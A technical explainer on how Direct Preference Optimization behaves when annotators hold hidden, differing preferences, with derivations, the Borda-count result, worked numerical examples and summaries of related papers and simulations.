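# Direct Preference Optimization when annotators hold different, unrecorded preferences

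## How Direct Preference Optimization learns from comparisons, and what hidden types change

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgments about which of two responses is better. Chatbot developers use it after the model has learned to predict text and imitate good answers. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second network, the reward model, to score responses roughly as people rank them. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that one supervised training run can pursue the same objective without a separate reward model. In their test on summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with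 57% for the reinforcement-learning method.

RLHF and DPO both assume that a single reward function lies behind all the comparisons. But annotators may want different things. Some prefer long answers and others short ones, and some want a blunt refusal where others want a careful explanation. If annotators fall into groups with different rewards, and nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, training still produces one model. The training loss determines how that model combines the groups' conflicting preferences, although nobody chose the loss for that purpose.

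### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt x, two responses to it, and an annotator's choice between them. The chosen response is usually written y_w (for "winning") and the rejected one y_l, so each record is a triple (x, y_w, y_l). The triple does not identify the annotator, even by an anonymous number. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used the Helpful and Harmless dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two machine-written responses and a label for the one a human preferred.

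Turning such choices into something trainable takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a reward r(x, y), a number for how much the annotator values it, and the annotator prefers response a to response b with probability

P(a ≻ b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns a reward gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. The curve flattens quickly, so past a gap of about 4, a stronger preference hardly changes how often a person picks response a. This flattening causes most of the problems when annotators disagree.

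### From reward to policy, and back again

A policy π is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training. (The formulas below hold for one fixed prompt, so x drops out of the notation.) Both RLHF and DPO look for the policy that maximises

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E_π[r(y)] is the expected reward of a response that the policy generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected value under π of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The number β controls how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the reference policy. Without that penalty, the model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if that response were unlike any on which the reward estimate is reliable.

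This problem has an exact solution. Write the objective as a single expectation and pull out −β:

E_π[r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))] = −β · E_π[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)))].

The denominator inside the logarithm is nearly a probability distribution; it only fails to sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then equals −β · KL(π ‖ π_r) + β log Z. The term β log Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π = π_r. The optimal policy is therefore π_r, which multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor exponential in its reward. This factor rises more steeply with reward when β is smaller.

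As a recipe this is useless, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π_r(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Any policy therefore corresponds to a reward for which it would be optimal. The first term on the right is the implicit reward of the policy, β times the log ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy. The term with Z is the same for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model only looks at gaps, so Z cancels:

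P(a ≻ b) = σ(β log(π_r(a) / π_ref(a)) − β log(π_r(b) / π_ref(b))).

Everything on the right is now a quantity that a language model can compute. The DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of the observed choices under this formula, averaged over the dataset:

L(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)))].

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the change of variables loses no generality, because every reward function has a policy whose implicit reward differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. They also note that DPO inherits the statistical guarantees of fitting a Bradley-Terry model, under suitable assumptions about the data. With enough data, DPO finds the right policy, provided a single reward function generated all the labels.

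Suppose there are only two possible responses, a and b, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, β is 0.5, and 75% of the labels favour a. The reward gap that produces 75% is log 3, about 1.10. Dividing by β doubles it, so the odds of a over b in the optimal policy are 3² = 9 to 1, and the trained model gives a with probability 0.9. The implicit rewards are 0.5 · log(0.9/0.5) = 0.29 for a and 0.5 · log(0.1/0.5) = −0.80 for b, which matches the reward gap of 1.10. At β = 1, the policy would give a exactly 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, one of the values Rafailov and colleagues tried, the model would almost never give b, because the odds would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1.

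Training reaches that point by gradient descent on the loss. Each comparison raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the opposite choice. At the solution above, the 75% of labels that favour response a each have weight 0.25 and the 25% that favour response b each have weight 0.75, so their contributions to the gradient cancel and training stops.

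### Annotators of different types

The 25% of labels that favor b have two possible explanations. Under the Bradley-Terry model, every annotator has the same reward function and picks b a quarter of the time, so the dissenting labels are noise in a shared taste. But the same labels could come from a population in which a quarter of the annotators reliably prefer b. Annotators commonly disagree. In the study by Rafailov and colleagues, human raters who compared DPO's summaries with those of a reinforcement-learning method agreed with one another on only 65% of judgments, which is compatible with either explanation.

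Two papers study DPO in this setting directly. In *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) aim to discover the groups of annotators and train a policy for each. They released the first version in May 2024. In the version published in May 2026 at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, they also argue for asking annotators to choose among three responses. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) keep a single policy for everyone and study how DPO affects it.

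Both start from much the same account of where the labels come from. Each annotator belongs to a type u, and annotators of the same type share a reward function r(y; u), but the dataset does not record anyone's type. In the version by Chidambaram and colleagues, each annotator's type is drawn at random from a finite list, and the annotator then labels multiple comparisons according to that type's rewards. They also assume that the prompts an annotator receives do not depend on type. This is reasonable when a labelling platform assigns prompts at random, but less so when people write their own, because someone who asks for legal advice may well differ in type from someone who asks for poems.

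Whether labels carry an annotator identifier greatly affects what an analyst can learn from such data. With anonymous data, nobody can link two labels by the same person. The pair with 75% of labels for a could come from a uniform population, where every annotator picks a with probability 0.75, or a split population, where three quarters of the annotators always pick a and the rest always pick b. Anonymous labels from these two populations are statistically identical. But if each annotator judges the pair twice, independently, and the two answers are kept together, 37.5% of annotators in the uniform population contradict themselves, while nobody in the split population does.

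An annotator identifier gives much less information than a type label, because it shows only that two answers came from the same person, whose type must still be inferred. Chidambaram and colleagues add such an identifier, an annotator index h, to each record in their dataset. Shirali and colleagues compare several levels of information, including fully anonymous labels, pairs of labels known to come from one person, and, most expensive, a label from every type on every comparison. The overview *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that binary labels from subpopulations with different preferences can mix in ways that no analysis can undo without additional structure.

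DPO as developers ordinarily run it ignores identifiers even where they exist. It trains on pooled data, all comparisons merged into one set. If type u makes up a share q_u of the annotators, a randomly chosen annotator prefers a to b with probability

P(a ≻ b) = Σ_u q_u · σ(r(a; u) − r(b; u)).

Each type's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the pooled preferences of a mixture generally do not. Two responses are too few to reveal the mismatch, because any single probability corresponds to some reward gap. Three responses can reveal it, because under a single reward function the gap from the first response to the third must equal the gap from first to second plus the gap from second to third. Suppose two equally common types rate three responses at 0, 4 and 8 (type A) and at 0, −1 and 0 (type B). In the pooled data, the second response beats the first 63% of the time, which corresponds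 to a gap of 0.51, and the third beats the second 86% of the time, a gap of 1.79. A single reward function that fits both figures must put the third response 2.30 above the first, which implies that the third wins 91% of their comparisons, but in the pooled data it wins 75%.

Shirali and colleagues prove the general point with a milder pair of types, whose rewards are (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4). The pooled gaps between adjacent responses add up to 2.42, only slightly more than the pooled gap of 2.40 between the first and third. The size of the failure evidently depends on how much the types differ, so the impossibility alone is no reason to think that a given dataset is badly affected. Still, a single implicit reward cannot reproduce all the label probabilities, however much data or model capacity is available, so training has to compromise among the pairs.

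### The average-reward policy, and where the derivation breaks

To say that such a compromise is good or bad one needs something to hold it against. Shirali and colleagues use the average reward, r̄(y) = Σ_u q_u · r(y; u), in place of the single reward in the original objective. The derivation above goes through unchanged, and the best policy for this benchmark is

π_avg(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r̄(y)/β) / Z̄,

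with Z̄ again the sum that makes the probabilities add to one.

Averaging rewards across people requires a common unit. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one of a sort, since a reward gap of 1 means a 73% chance of choosing the better response for anyone. The average therefore treats people who choose more consistently as if they care more, which may or may not be true. Choices do not fix the zero point of each type's scale, because adding a constant to all of one type's rewards does not change its choices. Shirali and colleagues use this fact to argue for their benchmark. Suppose a rule scores each response from the types' rewards for that response, and its ranking must stay the same however those zero points shift. Under weak regularity conditions, the rule must then be a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant. Weighting every person equally gives the average. The choice of benchmark is still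 disputed. Shirali and colleagues themselves call it a social and policy question, and Chidambaram and colleagues aim instead to limit the loss of the worst-served type.

When annotators have different hidden types, the DPO derivation fails at the step that converts rewards into label probabilities. Inverting the formula for π_avg still works, and the gap between its implicit rewards for a and b is the average gap, r̄(a) − r̄(b). The original derivation then applies σ to the implicit gap to get the probability of a label, which here gives σ(average gap). But the actual probability is the average of σ(gap) over the types, which differs because σ is curved. DPO adjusts the policy until its implicit reward fits the labels as well as it can, which in general leads to a policy other than π_avg.

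For the first two responses in the example, type A's reward for the second is 4 higher than for the first, type B's is 1 lower, and the types are equally common. The average gap is 1.5, which corresponds to a preference probability of σ(1.5) = 0.82. But annotators prefer the second response with probability (0.98 + 0.27)/2 = 0.63, so DPO fits an implicit gap of 0.51, about a third of the true average. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives each of the two responses probability 0.5, DPO's policy produces the second response 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the average-reward policy.

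Stronger feelings on type A's side would not help much either. If its gap rises from 4 to 40, the average gap rises from 1.5 to 19.5, but the share of labels for the second response only moves from 62.5% to 63.4%, because type A was already choosing it almost every time. When gaps are this large, a type's effect on the labels depends almost entirely on how many annotators it has. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) say in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that assuming uniform preferences causes a skew towards the majority, which is about right for a single pair of responses when both sides have strong feelings.

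When preferences are mild, the error nearly disappears because σ is close to a straight line around zero. If both gaps are ten times smaller, at 0.4 and −0.1, the average of σ(gap) is within a tenth of a percentage point of σ(average gap). If all types have the same gap, the two are equal. The harm therefore depends on how widely the gaps are spread and whether any of them reach the flat part of the curve. Collecting more labels does not reduce it, because the mismatch is in the probabilities themselves. RLHF has the same problem, since a reward model fitted to pooled data maximises the same likelihood, and Shirali and colleagues note that their analysis also applies to it. With many responses, DPO's implicit reward ends up ranking them by Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative.

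## What the pooled loss fits when annotators disagree

With only two responses, a and b, DPO has a single number to fit: the gap g between their implicit rewards. Let p be the share of pooled labels that favour a. The loss is

L(g) = −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(g)),

and its derivative with respect to g is σ(g) − p. Training stops where this is zero, at σ(g) = p, which means

g = log(p / (1 − p)).

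The learned gap is the log-odds of the pooled choice frequency. The hidden types' rewards affect it only through p, so two populations with the same p get the same policy, even if their average rewards point in opposite directions. In terms of the policy,

π(a) / π(b) = (π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer a by a reward gap of 1, and 30% prefer b by a gap of 4. A member of the majority picks a 73.1% of the time and a member of the minority picks it 1.8% of the time. The pooled frequency is

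p = 0.7 · 0.731 + 0.3 · 0.018 = 0.517,

which gives a learned gap of +0.07. The average gap is 0.7 · 1 − 0.3 · 4 = −0.5. DPO ranks a first, and the average reward ranks b first.

With a uniform reference policy, the log-odds of each policy equal its reward gap divided by β. At β = 1 the difference between the policies is fairly small: DPO's policy produces a with probability 0.52, and the average-reward policy would produce it with probability 0.38. At β = 0.1 the probabilities are 0.665 and 0.007. The policies move apart because the learned gap has the wrong sign, and as β approaches zero, one always produces a and the other always produces b. If the learned gap is too small but has the right sign, the error has little effect at low β, because both policies move towards the same response. In the earlier example with a learned gap of 0.51 and a true average of 1.5, both policies choose the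 better response at least 99% of the time when β is 0.1.

Here training lowers the average reward. If b has an average reward of 0 and a has one of −0.5, the untrained policy averages −0.25. DPO's policy averages −0.26 at β = 1 and −0.33 at β = 0.1.

The example belongs to a family that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use to criticise reward-model training, which has the same loss. They keep the majority's gap at 1 and let the minority's gap M grow. With a 70% majority, p falls towards 0.7 · 0.731 = 0.512, so it stays above one half and the learned gap stays positive, while the average gap, 0.7 − 0.3M, falls without limit. The learned gap stays positive for every M if the majority is above 68.4%.

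DPO's ranking depends on how strongly annotators prefer a response as well as how many prefer it. If the majority were 65% instead of 70%, with the minority's gap M still at 4, p would be 0.48 and DPO would rank b first. Majority members have a mild preference and choose b in 27% of their labels, while minority members almost never choose a. A majority member's frequency of choosing a is therefore 0.23 above one half, and a minority member's is 0.48 below it, so the minority's preference is four times as strong but counts about twice as much. Increasing M further could never raise that 0.48 above 0.5.

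### Three or more responses: the Borda ranking

With more responses, the learned rewards have no closed formula in general, but their order is known exactly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, and Shirali and colleagues adapted the result to DPO.

Write s(y) for the implicit reward of response y and P(y ≻ y′) for the pooled probability that a random annotator prefers y to y′. Let D be the distribution from which the developer draws both responses of a comparison, independently of each other. The Borda count of y is

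B(y) = Σ_y′ D(y′) · P(y ≻ y′),

where a response wins half the time against itself. With unlimited data, the DPO loss is, up to a constant factor,

L = −Σ_y Σ_y′ D(y) · D(y′) · P(y ≻ y′) · log σ(s(y) − s(y′)).

Now change the implicit reward of one response y and leave the others alone. Raising s(y) makes the comparisons that y wins more likely under the model and those that it loses less likely. Collecting both kinds of term gives

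∂L/∂s(y) = D(y) · Σ_y′ D(y′) · [σ(s(y) − s(y′)) − P(y ≻ y′)].

At the minimum this is zero for every response, so

Σ_y′ D(y′) · σ(s(y) − s(y′)) = B(y).

The left side is the rate at which the fitted model predicts that y beats a random alternative. The right side is the rate at which it really does. To get a ranking out of this, define the function

G(z) = Σ_y′ D(y′) · σ(z − s(y′)).

G is the same function for every response, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. The condition above becomes G(s(y)) = B(y), so s(a) is greater than s(b) exactly when B(a) is greater than B(b).

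The proof does not depend on where the pooled probabilities come from. Siththaranjan and colleagues let them come from any "hidden context", which includes an annotator's identity and, for instance, which of two sets of instructions the annotator was following. They also allow annotators who never make a mistake. Some responses may then win every comparison and the fitted rewards may grow without bound, so they add a small penalty on the squared rewards. When alternatives are drawn uniformly, the penalty adds another increasing term to G and the argument still holds.

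The theorem does need three assumptions. Unlimited data makes the observed frequencies equal to the probabilities P. An unrestricted policy lets each s(y) move independently, without which the derivatives need not all reach zero. A common distribution of alternatives makes G the same for every response. Suppose a developer compares response a only with weak drafts and response b only with polished ones. Then a may win more of its comparisons than b and still end up with the lower implicit reward, because the model takes the quality of the opposition into account. Sampling both responses from the same model satisfies this assumption; pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's does not. (D also appears in the Borda count itself, so the ranking can depend on which responses the developer chose to compare.)

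The theorem applies to the ranking of responses by implicit reward, not by probability. A response with the highest Borda count gets the largest proportional increase in probability, but it may still be rare after training if the reference policy almost never produced it.

The result also concerns only the order of the responses. In the previous section's example, type A rates three responses at 0, 4 and 8, and type B rates them at 0, −1 and 0. If the developer compares all pairs equally often, the best-fitting implicit rewards are 0, 0.22 and 1.52, while the average rewards are 0, 1.5 and 4. The order is right, but the gaps are far too small. The fitted win rate for each pair is off by seven percentage points. For example, the model predicts that the response with the highest average reward beats the one with the lowest 82% of the time, but it actually wins 75% of the time. The zero-gradient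 condition requires only that these errors cancel when averaged over each response's opponents, and they do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on a simple simulation in which the alternatives are numbers between 0 and 1. An alternative a below 0.8 has reward a for everyone. At or above 0.8, its reward is either 2a or 0, depending on a hidden coin flip, so its average reward is still a. But an alternative at 0.9 is preferred to nearly every other alternative under one outcome of the flip and to almost none under the other, so its Borda count is 0.5, the same as for an alternative at 0.4. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average at the top of the range. For DPO itself, Shirali and colleagues ran a simulation with forty possible responses and three types, and found that the trained policy largely followed the Borda order, about as closely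 as one can expect with limited data and imperfect optimisation.

With two responses, the one that wins more than half the pooled labels has the higher Borda count, so the learned ranking follows the majority. With three, the ranking can differ from the majority's, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the majority agrees with the average reward on every pair. For example, suppose 51% of annotators give rewards of 10, 1 and 0 to responses a, b and c, the other 49% give them 0, 2 and 1, and everyone always picks the response they value more. Response a has the highest average reward and wins 51% of the labels against each rival. But b wins every label against c and 49% against a, so its average win rate over its two rivals is 74.5%, compared with 51% for a. The learned ranking puts b first, even though just over half the annotators strongly prefer a, because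 the Borda count reflects b's wide margin over c but not how much a's supporters prefer it.

The Borda ranking is correct for some populations. A random annotator's reward for a response differs from the average over annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if these differences are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response, then under a mild further condition the learned ranking matches the average-reward ranking. Normally distributed noise is enough. They take this as grounds for some optimism, which seems fair for ordinary noise in judgment. But these assumptions describe hidden types poorly. Types who disagree about politics or refusals will disagree much more over some responses than over others, and someone who likes one long answer will tend to like the next.

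### Whose preferences count for more

The Borda count can be read as a rule for how much each annotator contributes to a response's score. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when annotators always choose the response they value more, and alternatives are drawn uniformly, a response's Borda count is its average percentile across annotators, where each annotator ranks all the responses on their own scale. Someone who finds a response dangerous and someone who finds it slightly duller than every other response both rank it last, so both contribute the same near-zero score. Bradley-Terry annotators sometimes choose the response they value less, especially when they value the two almost equally. This smooths the percentile, but each annotator's contribution still lies between 0 and 1.

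Whether that is a defect depends on what the strong preferences are. Someone who finds the 70/30 result outrageous might not if the minority strongly preferred something repugnant. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a rule giving full weight to extreme feelings would let a small group with the most extreme ones steer the model, which they call potentially quite dangerous. The average-reward benchmark is such a rule.

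Aouad and colleagues describe the weighting more exactly for rewards that are linear in a response's features. Let φ(y) be a vector of features of response y, for example the activations in a language model's last hidden layer. A person with preference vector θ gives y the reward θ · φ(y). If X is the difference between the feature vectors of two responses, that person prefers the one that comes first in the difference with probability σ(X · θ). The benchmark is now the average preference vector, E[θ]. Fitting a single vector θ̂ to the pooled labels and setting the gradient to zero gives

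E_X[σ(X · θ̂) X] = E_X[E_θ[σ(X · θ)] X].

This equation resembles the one for the Borda count, with features in place of individual responses. To get further, Aouad and colleagues assume that X has a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix C. A standard identity called Stein's lemma, which comes from integration by parts, then says that E[f(X) X] = C · E[∇f(X)] for any smooth function f that does not grow too fast. The gradient of σ(X · θ) with respect to X is σ′(X · θ) θ. Applying the identity to both sides and cancelling C leaves

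θ̂ ∝ E_θ[w(θ) θ], with w(θ) = E_X[σ(X · θ) · (1 − σ(X · θ))].

The fitted vector points in the direction of a weighted mean of everyone's preference vectors. Each person's weight increases with σ(1 − σ), the variance of a single choice, which is 0.25 when the person is indifferent and close to 0 when the person almost always picks the same side. People who waver therefore get more weight than people with decided preferences.

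If a person's reward gaps over the sampled pairs have a standard deviation of 1, that person's weight is about 0.21. The weight falls to 0.09 if the gaps are four times as large, and to 0.04 if they are ten times as large. But each person adds their weight multiplied by their preference vector to the fitted vector, and the preference vector also becomes four or ten times as long. The products are about 0.21, 0.36 and 0.39. Aouad and colleagues write that this product tends to zero, so that in the limit the people who care most have no effect on the fit. That seems to be a slip, because the weight shrinks only as fast as the vector grows, and the product levels off at about 0.40. As in the 70/30 example, people with strong preferences each have roughly the same amount of influence, in their preferred direction, and lose any further influence that the strength of their preference would give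 them under averaging.

Disagreement alone therefore does no harm in this linear setting. If everyone's gaps have the same spread, all the weights are equal and θ̂ points in the right direction, however much people's tastes conflict. The distortion arises when the groups also differ in how strong their preferences are. Aouad and colleagues give a small case with two features and two equally common types, whose preference vectors are (2, −1) and (0, 1). If we call the features accuracy and length, the first type cares a lot about accuracy and dislikes length, while the second only wants longer answers. The average vector is (1, 0), so the population is neutral about length on average. With independent standard normal feature differences, the type with stronger preferences gets a weight of 0.14 and the other gets 0.21, so the fitted vector is proportional to (1, 0.23). A policy trained towards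 it would favour an answer that is one unit less accurate and five units longer, even though that answer is worse by the average reward.

The two types in this case differ from the average by equal and opposite amounts, so a symmetric population is not enough to protect the standard loss. (Symmetry is enough for the sign estimator, the alternative loss that Aouad and colleagues propose.)

They estimated the size of the effect in a simulation. They took 200 "digital twins", language-model personas built from long interviews with real people, and had GPT-4o-mini estimate how likely each persona was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They fitted a preference vector of 2,880 numbers to each persona and treated the average of those vectors as the truth. A single vector fitted to pooled labels in the usual way pointed 63 degrees away from that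 average and reversed its ranking of the two responses on about 12% of pairs. When they exaggerated the differences between personas twelvefold, the figures rose to 74 degrees and 18%. Some of the 63 degrees is probably ordinary estimation error, since the personas' choice probabilities differed by only ten percentage points on average and there were thousands of coefficients to fit. The increase when personas differed more is better evidence of distortion. Still, real feature differences are not normally distributed, so the weighting formula is best taken as a guide to the direction of the bias.

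These results are about fitting a reward. They carry over to DPO if the implicit reward can take the same linear form.

### When the policy cannot express every reward

The Borda proof let the implicit reward of each response move on its own. A real language model cannot do that. It has a fixed number of weights and vastly more possible prompts and responses, so changing a weight to make one response likelier changes others too. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in this case. The implicit rewards that the model can express form a surface inside the much larger space of all reward functions. DPO picks the point on that surface that minimises

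Σ n(y, y′) · KL(P(y ≻ y′) ‖ σ(s(y) − s(y′))),

where the sum runs over pairs of responses, n(y, y′) is the number of times the dataset compares them, and KL measures how far the predicted choice probability is from the true one. The formula is just the DPO loss with a constant removed. If the surface contains a reward that reproduces all the probabilities, the counts n make no difference. If it doesn't, they decide which pairs the model fits well and which it sacrifices.

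Gopalan and colleagues assume a single true reward and no hidden types, but their formula also holds for pooled probabilities, because removing the constant requires no assumption about how the labels arose. Hidden types and a restricted policy are therefore separate sources of error, and both can affect the same training run.

Their example shows how bad the restriction can be even when annotators don't disagree. Three responses a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for every annotator. The reference policy is uniform, and the trainable policy has one adjustable number t, with probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1. Raising t makes a more likely and b less likely, and c's probability always stays between theirs. The implicit rewards are βt, −βt and 0, apart from a shared constant. If nearly all the comparisons are between a and c, whose true rewards differ by 1, DPO sets βt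 close to 1. That fits the a–c labels almost perfectly but ranks b, the best response, last. At β = 1, the trained policy produces a 67% of the time and b 9% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.85, down from 1 under the reference policy. If most comparisons were between a and b instead, t would be negative and b would rank first.

Comparing all three pairs equally often helps, but DPO still does not recover the Borda order b, a, c, which for a single reward function is also the true order. It ranks the responses b, c, a, because this policy cannot put a above c without also putting b below it. In the proof, the only derivative to set to zero is now the one for t. A large network has one derivative for each weight, and setting each to zero only balances the errors in many responses' win rates against one another.

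DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same target when the policy is unrestricted, but they differ when it is restricted. The reward model can still learn rewards of 1, 2 and 0 from the labels, even if most of the labels concern a and c. The reinforcement-learning step then searches the available policies for the one with the highest expected reward after the penalty. In the example, this step makes t negative, and at β = 1 the resulting policy produces b about two thirds of the time. Its expected reward cannot fall below that of the reference policy, because the reference policy is always available and incurs no penalty. Both methods have to compromise, but RLHF does so when choosing a policy, based on reward, while DPO does so when fitting labels, based on how often each pair appears in the dataset. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also attributes the difference to the data. It derives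 a reward function for DPO that is defined by the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, and concludes that DPO and RLHF may converge to very different policies.

The comparison somewhat favors RLHF because it assumes that the reward model learns the correct reward, even though a reward model also has a limited number of weights. The general analysis by Gopalan and colleagues also applies only when β is large enough to keep the trained policy near the reference policy, and developers often choose small values. When annotator types are hidden, even a perfectly flexible reward model learns the Borda ranking. In the 70/30 example, the policy can express any gap, so RLHF would make the same mistake as DPO.

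The same limit applies to AuxDPO, the remedy Gopalan and colleagues propose. It adds an adjustable offset to each response's implicit reward during training, to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, scored 52% on that exam after AuxDPO and 47% after ordinary DPO. When trained on a general feedback dataset instead, it scored 39% after AuxDPO and 27% after ordinary DPO, compared with 25% before training. Exam questions have one right answer, so differences of taste cannot explain the gap between the methods. The result fits the claim that restricted policies matter in large models, but a better score alone does not show why the method works.

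Shirali and colleagues made the one direct comparison of reward modelling and DPO with hidden annotator types. They relabelled Anthropic's dialogue data using three simulated types, who prefer long, short and mid-length text, and assigned each comparison to a randomly chosen type. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on these anonymous labels, once as a reward model and once with DPO. The reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and DPO's implicit reward agreed on 67.4%. In the idealised setting of the Borda theorem, both methods learn the same ranking, so the 22-point gap must come from departures from that setting, namely a restricted policy, limited data or incomplete optimisation. The experiment does not separate these causes. It does suggest that, for these types, the pooled labels contained most of the information about the average ranking, and that DPO lost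 much of it for reasons other than annotator disagreement.

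## How the learned policy goes wrong

### Compromise responses win

Suppose a language model can summarise a text at three lengths, and three equally common types of annotator disagree about which is best. Type A wants long summaries, type B wants short ones, and type C slightly prefers medium length. Shirali and colleagues give them these rewards:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
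| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

DPO ranks medium length first because it has the highest Borda count, even though it has the lowest average reward. When annotators compare medium with short, types A and C each choose medium 73% of the time and type B chooses it 5% of the time, which averages to 50.3%. Type B's preference for short is three times as strong as A's or C's preference for medium, but it moves B's choices only about twice as far from an even split. Types A and C together outnumber B two to one, so medium narrowly wins. The comparison between medium and long mirrors this one, and medium wins it by the same margin.

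DPO learns a very slight preference for medium summaries, giving them an implicit reward 0.013 higher than the other two lengths. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, DPO's policy produces each length about a third of the time. At β = 0.1 it produces medium summaries 36% of the time, whereas the average-reward policy would produce them less than 2% of the time. At β = 0.01 DPO's policy produces them 64% of the time.

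The example is also sensitive to the exact rewards. If types A and B valued their favourite lengths at 4.3 instead of 4, medium would lose. The example becomes robust if A and B give medium a reward of 2 instead of 1. Medium then wins at least 53.7% of its comparisons however much A and B value their favourites, and at β = 0.1 DPO produces it at least 69% of the time. Medium has the lowest average reward of the three lengths when A and B value their favourites above 5.

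Shirali and colleagues' forty-response simulation shows the same pattern in a trained policy. The three types' ideal responses lay at −10, 0 and 10 on a circular scale. DPO's policy favoured responses near 0, whereas the average-reward policy favours those near −10 and 10.

They call this "mediocrity promotion", but someone who wanted to protect the worst-served type might choose medium summaries on purpose, because medium gives every type a reward of 1, while the average-reward policy gives type C almost nothing. DPO is not designed to protect that type, though, and with other rewards the same counting of votes favours the response that hurts a minority most.

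A single reward function that scores medium length 0.013 higher than the other lengths reproduces all three pooled win rates exactly, so the labels look like those of annotators who all have the same preferences and hardly care about length.

### The choice of comparisons changes the ranking

DPO's ranking can reverse while every annotator's rewards stay the same. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types rate responses a, b and c at 6, 1 and 4 (type A) and at 3, 9 and 4 (type B). Response b has the highest average reward, 5, followed by a with 4.5 and c with 4. Response b beats a in only 50.2% of direct comparisons, and a beats c 57% of the time, while b beats c only 52% of the time. Type B almost always chooses b over c, but type A almost always chooses c over b, so their votes nearly cancel.

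The Borda count weights these results by how often each opponent appears in the dataset. Suppose *a* and *b* are equally common. If *c* makes up 2% of the sampled responses, *b* ranks first because the direct contest between *a* and *b* decides the order. If *c* makes up 4%, comparisons with *c* carry enough weight to put *a* first. The order switches at about 3.7%, however many labels the developer collects. If all three responses are equally common and β is 0.1, DPO's policy produces *a* 62% of the time and *b* 32%, while the average-reward policy would produce *b* 99% of the time.

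Adding a new response means raising its share from zero. If the example contains only a and b, DPO ranks b first. Suppose we then add a response that both types rate at 2 and that is neither type's favourite. With uniform sampling, a's Borda count is then 0.62 and b's is 0.55, so DPO ranks a above b. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle from social choice theory (the study of rules for combining individual preferences) which requires that the order of two options not depend on whether a third is available. A developer who adds a batch of refusals to the candidate responses, or changes the model that writes the candidates, may therefore reorder responses that were already in the dataset.

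To see how often real disagreements would allow such reversals, Shirali and colleagues used 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They treated each question's answer options as the responses and sorted respondents into types by party leaning. The surveys contain no pairwise comparisons, so they estimated rewards from the share of each type that picked each option. They assumed that a type picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of that type's reward for the option, so the logarithm of the share gives the reward up to a constant. They then calculated pairwise win rates and Borda counts from these rewards, without training any model with DPO.

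They then searched for the smallest change from uniform sampling shares that would alter the Borda ranking. They measured the change by total variation distance, which is how much probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For 306 of the 1,519 questions, some change could alter the ranking, and for 136 it could replace the top option. For half of the 306, a distance below 0.23 was enough.

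In one example, 5,101 people were asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The answer "not at all likely" has the highest average reward. Under uniform sampling, "not too likely" has the highest Borda count, although each party group ranked it only second or third. Shifting the sampling shares by 0.2 changes which answer has the highest Borda count.

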